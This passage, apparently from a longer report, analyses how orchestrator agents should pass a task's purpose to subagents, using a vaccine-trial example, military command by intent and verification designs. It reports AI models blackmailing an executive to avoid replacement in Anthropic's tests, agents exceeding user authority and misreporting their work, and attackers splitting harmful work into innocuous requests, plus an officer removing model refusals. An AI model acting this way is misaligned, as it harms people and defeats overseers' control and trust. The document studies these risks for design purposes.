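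Smaller accounts describe what a parent may forget to pass down. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) examines a programming session in which two of four subagents had to learn the same part of the code separately. He concluded that he had split the work too finely, and he now groups tasks by the knowledge they need. In a later session, he found that subagents did not inherit the "skills" (files of working guidance) he had loaded for the main agent, so the orchestrator has to tell each subagent which guidance to read.

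Garg also found that information passed up to the orchestrator can do damage. His orchestrator checked on a running subagent by fetching its whole transcript, which added tens of thousands of tokens to the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends separate contexts mainly for subtasks that produce more than a thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job. For example, a subagent might read a customer's entire order history and return 50 to 100 tokens. It also recommends clear criteria for what the subtask should extract, so the summary will probably leave out anything the parent did not foresee.

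### Harm split into harmless pieces

In all these accounts the user and the orchestrator meant well. A worker that sees only a small piece of a task can also help someone with bad intentions. Suppose the vaccine's manufacturer wants to find the participants who withdrew and put pressure on them. It could ask one worker which towns the trial's clinics were in, another to collect public complaints about side effects, and a third to draft a friendly letter. Each worker could reasonably agree to its part, although none would agree to the whole job.

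Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe this weakness in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, using a term from the study of organisations. A subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions he carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for an AI agent, so it complies with any request that does not break a definite rule. If agent A delegates to B, and B to C, each can act as an "unthinking router", passing on a slight misunderstanding of the intent or a harm that is visible only in context. They want agents to recognise when a request that breaks no rule is still doubtful enough to challenge or refer to a person.

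Tomašev and colleagues make this argument about how such chains should behave but report no experiment on it. The basic problem has occurred in at least one real case. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers had split their work into requests that each looked harmless.

Passing down the purpose works well when an honest parent has made a mistake, but poorly against a dishonest parent, who also writes the statement of purpose. The manufacturer could tell all three workers that it was arranging a follow-up health survey, and they might then help more readily than if they had been told nothing.

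The user's original words are harder to falsify than a parent's summary of them. If the user typed the whole plan into one system, giving every subagent that text would reveal the plan. But if the user split the plan first and sent the pieces separately, no single text would contain it, and someone would have to look at several pieces together to notice the pattern. A reviewer could do this from the recorded messages of a factored cognition tree, but not by approving one step at a time.

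An agent that suspects something is wrong may still not object. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents with junior aircrew and doctors who hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. AI models tend to agree with whoever is instructing them, so a subagent could be reluctant to refuse a request it had good reason to doubt. In the break-even model, *r* would then be low because of reluctance rather than ignorance.

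They also argue that small contexts protect privacy, a benefit separate from checking. A task that needs a lot of background exposes more private information, so a delegator can give a task that needs none to an agent it trusts less. A hospital might let an outside agent add up a column of figures without telling it whose they are.

### Agents that pursue the goal too far

An agent that knows and pursues the overall goal has a reason to go beyond its subtask. The best-known evidence for this is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests, published in June 2025. Anthropic placed sixteen models from several developers in fictional companies, usually with a business goal and access to the company's email. In one scenario, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, and an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. The emails revealed that the executive was having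 an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

When Anthropic removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the models almost never did this. Some did it when threatened with replacement, even without a conflicting goal, so the assigned goal was not the only cause. Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the model few other options, and said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

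Anthropic's test is only loosely related to a statement of purpose, because it assigned the models a goal to pursue. If the leaf assigned page 212 is told "The panel must judge whether the vaccine is safe," it learns why somebody wants the answer without becoming responsible for the verdict. The Army's commander's intent gives subordinates both the reason and the responsibility. A parent could give a subagent the purpose as background and add that its job ends with its reply. Nobody seems to have measured whether models treat a purpose given as background differently from an assigned goal.

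The risk also depends on what the agent can do. The tested models could read private email and send messages, while a leaf subagent that can only read page 212 and write a reply has little opportunity to exceed its subtask, however strongly the vaccine goal influences it. A designer worried about this risk could limit a subagent's tools and still tell it the purpose.

Reports from ordinary users show that agents do exceed their instructions, usually in less dramatic ways. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent did delegated work in ways its user had not expected. They excluded plain failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem. They found 4,367 such posts. The agents' conduct included exceeding the authority the user had given, misreporting what they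 had done, and using up time and money without making progress. The model missed about a third of the cases that human readers identified in a validation sample, and people post more about unusual trouble than about routine work, so the failure rate cannot be estimated from these numbers.

Mittal and colleagues then questioned 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice. In another study they cite, users whose agent had overstepped its authority often regretted letting it act, even when they rated the final result a success. Checking only the result would miss this kind of fault, which lies in what the agent did along the way. Neither study recorded how much each agent knew about the user's purpose, so they don't show whether knowing more makes overstepping more likely. An agent might delete a file because it was pursuing the wider goal too eagerly,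 or because nobody had told it why the file mattered.

### Commanding agents by intent

Armed forces have the longest experience of letting subordinates act on a stated purpose, and some officers now want to do the same with AI agents. Nichols (2026), a U.S. Air Force cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, that the U.S. military should treat agents as subordinates with a commander, a mission and an intent. He thinks agents should be able to carry out the intent when they lose contact with their commander. This is partly why he wants units to run models on their own equipment, since an enemy or a contract dispute can cut off access to a company's data centre.

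His evidence comes from a hobby in which dozens of agents on computers in his basement find and buy underpriced computer hardware, and keep working when he cannot be reached. He says he knows that agents can receive intent because he failed to convey it at first, then refined his method until he learned how. He gives no success rate, and he admits that the hobby does not carry over to a fight, since only his own money is at risk.

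Nichols also removes the refusals that developers train into models, then retests the models before using them. In the terms of Tomašev and colleagues, this widens the zone of indifference. The modified agents have fewer fixed rules to stop them, so more depends on how they read the intent and on the limits Nichols places on their tools.

He cites a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as a sign that the government is moving toward his position. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Under the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), systems in use should be steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Nguyen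 and Horowitz note in the introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

Nichols argues that respect requires discretion, because only something that could break a rule can choose to follow it. That reads a lot into the phrase, since an agent could also respect the chain of command by stopping to ask whenever its orders no longer fit, which is nearly the opposite of what he recommends. Section 3(a) sets no rule about how much of a commander's intent an agent should know or when it may depart from its instructions.

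In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious case for the same idea. They want a machine to act freely within the bounds of a human commander's intent, because direct control fails when an enemy jams the link and is too slow otherwise. They also reproduce an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. Risk acceptance and competence do, but mutual trust does not, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine does not trust the commander in return. Shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative are marked "Yes and No".

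Hepworth and colleagues expect more misinterpretation in complex surroundings. If they are right, a machine is least able to repair an order in the surroundings where orders fail most often. In that case, the break-even model would overstate the benefit of giving intent to a machine in battle, because it treats *q* and *r* as independent.

Philosopher Jovana Davidovic doubts that a commander's intent survives at all, because an agent built on a language model turns the commander's aim into sub-goals and reorders them as conditions change. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector, which might set its own goals for surveillance and interception and rearrange them when a new radar track appears. Such an agent also interprets the order in light of past events it remembers, so two situations that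 look the same to the commander may lead to different actions. A rule about when to call a human would not prevent this, because the model also interprets the rule.

In early 2026, the U.S. Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". That is close to the Army's description of an intent statement, except that an orchestrator reads it.

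Human subordinates reinterpret intent too, and Shattuck's company commanders often departed from what their battalion commander wanted. But the risk that worries Davidovic grows with the depth of the tree. If each split preserved the intent 95% of the time, three splits would preserve it about 86% of the time and six splits about 74%. Giving every subagent the commander's exact words would prevent changes in wording, but each subagent would still interpret them.

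Her main point is about responsibility. Human judgement is meant to explain why a force struck one target and not another, and she argues that a commander's intent cannot explain this once an agent has translated it many times. She rejects the objection that people exercise judgement when they build and test the agent, because she thinks this is too far removed from the outcome. She does not expect people to supervise such agents as they work, because the agents would make so many decisions that another agent would have to supervise them. Her argument is conceptual, and she says there is no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management system she uses as an illustration, has a language model at its core.

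Nichols agrees that an agent cannot answer for its actions, so he concludes that the commander who fielded it must answer for everything it does. He wants trial units to keep records of the mission orders, the tasks that agents set one another and every human intervention. He adds that agents running the same model can all fail together, whereas one soldier's bad day affects only that soldier. He would use agents first in intelligence and cyber operations and hold off on lethal force. Davidovic would not accept that intelligence is a safe place to start, because the analysis often determines which target a commander later decides to strike.

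## Designs that pass down a short purpose and keep subtasks checkable

A parent can give a worker more than a bare question but less than a full commander's intent. Engineers have built several such designs and proposed others. Tests of these designs compare whole systems, so we can learn little from them about the effect of telling a worker the purpose.

### A separate field for the purpose

The simplest design puts the purpose in its own field of the brief, next to the instruction, with a fixed maximum length. The worker at the root writes it once, and software copies it into every brief, so no parent lower down can reword it. Two sentences are enough to state the reason for the root task and its intended result. The length limit also helps prevent the problem Dotterer saw in army companies, where the intent grew into a second plan.

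Because the field is separate, software can leave it out of the copy that a checker reads. If the statement turns out to be wrong, a reviewer knows which workers read it. Nobody seems to have tested such a field.

In a stricter version, the root chooses the purpose from a short list, which adds fewer bits to each message than free text does. A list suits an organisation whose jobs recur, such as a drug regulator, but not a tree that has to handle any question.

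Some existing briefs have most of this structure but leave out the overall purpose. In *Partial Routing* (2026), a lead model starts each worker with a fresh context and a brief containing the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the acceptance criteria. The objective appears to cover only the worker's assignment, so a parent could fill in all four parts for page 212 without mentioning the panel.

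### The original request as background

Copying the user's request into each brief means no one has to write a separate statement of purpose. In OneDayAgent, Zheng and colleagues put the whole request at the top of every subtask's prompt, marked "for reference only", and instruct the worker to complete only its own subtask. The worker can see what the whole job is for without being responsible for all of it, but no test of the system has removed the request to measure its effect.

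A request may not state its purpose. For example, "Summarise the side-effect tables in this report" doesn't mention the decision that depends on the summary. A request can also be slanted. If the user adds that the panel would like to approve the vaccine by Friday, the software copies that preference into every brief.

In OneDayAgent, each worker returns only its reasoning, a list of files and a short summary of what it completed, so a leaf that noticed the missing participants would have no obvious place to report them. A design that includes a field for the purpose therefore also needs a reply field for problems that affect it.

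The final check against the original request would probably not reveal the missing participants either, because Zheng and colleagues instruct the verifier to fail a job only if a main file is missing or empty, its contents are clearly wrong or irrelevant, or a critical requirement has no output.

### Stating what the parent keeps

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a rule that a subagent starting another subagent must state the work it is handing over and the work it will still do itself. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the call and tells it to do the work directly. The rule is meant to stop an agent from passing its whole task to a copy of itself, which might do the same, and so on without end.

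They argue that delegation must eventually stop because every level keeps part of the work, so the system needs no fixed limit on depth. This holds only if the kept part is substantial. An agent could keep "checking the result" and hand over everything else, and the software can judge what was kept only from the agent's description. The rule also exempts the root agent, agents that can only read, and parents that hand out several independent tasks at once. The parents in the vaccine tree hand out their questions in parallel, so the rule would not apply to them.

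Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they did not run the system without the rule. Their benchmark tests reasoning over long texts. Their system handles this mainly by making a separate model call for each item, so subagents may seldom have started subagents of their own.

Reading the two statements together could still help with purpose. Suppose the leaf's parent wrote that it was handing over "check that the rows on page 212 add up" and keeping "combine the replies for pages 201 to 240". A reviewer who knew about the panel could see that neither covers who the tables leave out. The leaf could see the same gap only if it also knew the purpose.

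Their system also keeps every message in a session, and subagents can search and reopen them. A worker with a narrow instruction could therefore find the user's original words, as with Ought's pointers, but only if it had a reason to look.

### Checks agreed in advance

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a parent should delegate a subtask only if it has a precise way to verify the result. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the parent splits the subtask again, until it can check each piece with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test. They call this contract-first decomposition and report no experiment on it.

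This rule favours questions that are easy to check, such as "Do the rows add up?" A question like "Could this table mislead a panel judging safety?" doesn't meet the rule as it stands, and a parent that keeps splitting it may be left with only arithmetic checks.

For work that is hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more trusted worker or expensive supervision. When success is a matter of preference, they want a person to specify it and give repeated feedback. They also allow short, predictable, low-stakes tasks to skip the whole procedure, because arranging the contract could cost more than the task is worth.

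For high-stakes tasks that need a lot of context, they add that an agent should have access to sensitive systems only while it is working and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. Under their reasoning about privacy, a parent could give page 212 to a cheap worker that it trusts little, but that worker would have no reason to mention the footnote.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this idea. A planner, GPT-4.1, splits a task into subtasks and writes checks for each one before any worker starts. Some checks are short programs, and others are written criteria that a model applies. The workers, copies of the cheaper GPT-4o mini, never see the original task. If an answer fails any check, the worker gets the reason and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

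They compared this with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a similar team whose checker had only the subtask's instruction to judge by. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| | Single agent | Team, generic checker | Team, checks written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Short programs | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Harder programs | 36.5 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
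| School mathematics | 91.8 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

The checks written in advance clearly beat the generic checker on programs and mathematics, but their lead over the single agent was small, at three of 74 tasks on the harder programs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the single agent did best on the news questions. It got 84.4 per cent right, compared with 79.0 for the team with a generic checker and 64.6 for the team with advance checks. Nearly all the checks for those questions were written in natural language, which a model has to interpret.

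Xu and colleagues also measured how often wrong answers passed and right answers failed. If these rates are shares of all 74 harder programming tasks, which fits their other figures, the generic checker passed all 53 wrong programs, while the advance checks passed 17 of 44 wrong programs and rejected 16 of 30 correct ones. On the 500 Olympiad problems, 277 of the 294 wrong answers had passed. The system retries until an answer passes, so most of the errors left at the end are ones its checks cannot catch.

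One of their examples shows how a check can make up for what a worker does not know. The task was to find a value of *x* that never solves a certain equation, whatever the value of *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so both look like answers. But at −2 the numerator is also zero, and the original equation holds for every *a*. The generic checker was given only the previous step and accepted both values. The planner had sent the original equation to the final step and written a program to test the answer. This setup caught the mistake, but either the equation or the program could have made the difference.

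In the vaccine tree, a parent could put part of the purpose into a check, such as "the reply must state which participants the table covers". A bare "yes" would fail, so the leaf would look again and find the footnote without learning about the panel. This works only for omissions the parent can foresee, and Christiano's advice on wording questions has the same limit.

### Telling the worker but not the checker

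Role-based disclosure gives workers the purpose or withholds it according to their jobs. A worker who produces an answer knows the purpose, so they can report what the instruction missed. A separate checker judges the answer and records the result before learning the purpose. Forensic laboratories order information in a similar way through sequential unmasking, but there one examiner goes through both stages.

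Nobody seems to have tested the whole arrangement, but Song (2026) tested something close to the checker's part of it in *Cross-Context Review*. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Some reviewers saw only the finished work, and others also saw the prompt that had produced it.

Reviewers who saw only the work found 27 per cent of the planted errors, against 22 per cent for those who also had the prompt. Reviewers without the prompt also had a smaller share of false alarms among their reports. But the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Reviewers without the prompt did far better in the first run and slightly worse in the third, and Song has withdrawn an earlier claim that they did better in every run.

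Reviewers without the prompt found 13 per cent of the errors that made the work unsuitable for its intended setting, and reviewers with it found 9 per cent, although background should help most with such errors. The study is weak evidence that a checker can do without the purpose at first, because it had one author, one model and artificial errors, and because a prompt describes what to produce more than why.

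The arrangement requires a second worker, the checker, to read every page. The first worker's reply can also reveal the purpose to the checker, who is not supposed to know it, for example by saying that the omission "matters for judging safety". The first worker therefore has to report facts without explaining why they matter, and the checker must not delete a true statement because it seems irrelevant.

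Role-based disclosure fails when the correct answer depends on the purpose. Suppose the question is "How many participants had severe side effects?" A doctor asking what to expect in patients who finish the course needs the table's figure, but the panel needs one that includes people who withdrew. A checker that doesn't know the purpose would approve the table's figure for both, and might reject a larger figure that was correct for the panel. In such cases the parent should state in the instruction whom to count, or tell the checker the purpose from the start.

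### Four briefs for page 212

The briefs below show what each design would mean for the leaf on page 212. Nobody has run these briefs, so the replies and checking times are illustrations, and a particular model might do better or worse.

The first brief contains only the instruction:

> Do the rows of the table on page 212 add up to the total in the text? Answer yes or no.

The leaf answers "Yes". A checker reads the table and one sentence of text, which takes about a minute. The parent learns nothing about the footnote or the unclear entry "severe, n.r.".

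The second brief adds permission to escalate:

> Do the rows of the table on page 212 add up to the total in the text? Answer yes or no. If you cannot answer from this page, or an entry is unclear, say what the problem is.

The leaf probably answers "Yes. The entry 'severe, n.r.' is unclear but does not affect the sum." The parent can then ask another leaf to look for a list of abbreviations. The checker still needs only about a minute, because it reads the same table and confirms one entry. The withdrawals remain hidden because the footnote is clear and the sum is right.

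Software can return control to the parent even when the worker hasn't noticed a problem. In *ScopeAct* (2026), a system that operates phone apps, one agent sets subgoals and another chooses the taps and typing. The first agent takes back control after 12 actions, whatever the second has achieved. This limit catches a stuck worker, but it would not help with the leaf on page 212, which finishes in a single step.

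The third brief adds a purpose of two sentences and a place to report what the leaf notices:

> Purpose, for background only: A panel must judge whether this vaccine is safe. The finished work should tell the panel how far the trial report supports a decision.
>
> Task: Do the rows of the table on page 212 add up to the total in the text? Answer yes or no. Then, in at most two sentences, add anything else on this page that the panel should know.

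A likely reply is "Yes. The table covers only participants who completed the course, so it understates the harm. The entry 'n.r.' probably means 'not recorded'." The panel hears about the omission, but the reply mixes facts with guesses, because page 212 does not show how many people withdrew or how ill they were, and it does not explain the abbreviation. The checker has to read the whole page and judge both guesses, which might take three minutes. A checker that also knows the purpose may find the same guesses convincing.

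The fourth version keeps the purpose and separates the roles. The worker receives this:

> Purpose, for background only: A panel must judge whether this vaccine is safe and needs to know how far the trial report supports a decision.
>
> Task: Do the rows of the table on page 212 add up to the total in the text? Answer yes or no. Then list up to two other facts on this page that the panel should know. Include only what a reader of the page can confirm. Copy unclear entries exactly, and do not explain why the facts matter.

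The checker receives page 212, the question, the reply and this instruction:

> Mark each statement in the reply as supported by the page, contradicted by it, or not settled by it. Do not remove a statement because it seems irrelevant.

Once the checker has recorded its marks, it receives a second message:

> The question is part of a panel's work to judge whether the vaccine is safe. List anything else on the page that the panel should know. Do not change your earlier marks.

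The worker's reply is now likely to be "Yes. A footnote limits the table to participants who completed the course. One entry reads 'severe, n.r.', which the page does not explain." The checker can confirm all three statements from the page and then reread it for omissions in perhaps five minutes. The parent receives a verified fact and can ask another leaf how many participants withdrew and why.

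Some errors remain. If the rule about who counts is on page 31, neither the worker nor the checker will see it. A wrong purpose would mislead the worker, and also the checker in its second reading. If the worker and checker are copies of one model, they may also misread the table in the same way.

Checking a hundred leaves takes 500 minutes with the fourth version and 100 with the first. A parent could avoid much of the extra time by using the full procedure only for replies that report extra facts and checking the rest for a minute each. If one leaf in ten reports extra facts, the total falls to 140 minutes. In the break-even model, with a correct answer worth 100 minutes of checkers' time, this lowers the misfit rate at which telling the leaf the purpose becomes worthwhile from about 11.5 to 4.6 per cent. But if the leaf had the purpose and still missed the footnote, nobody would reread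 page 212.
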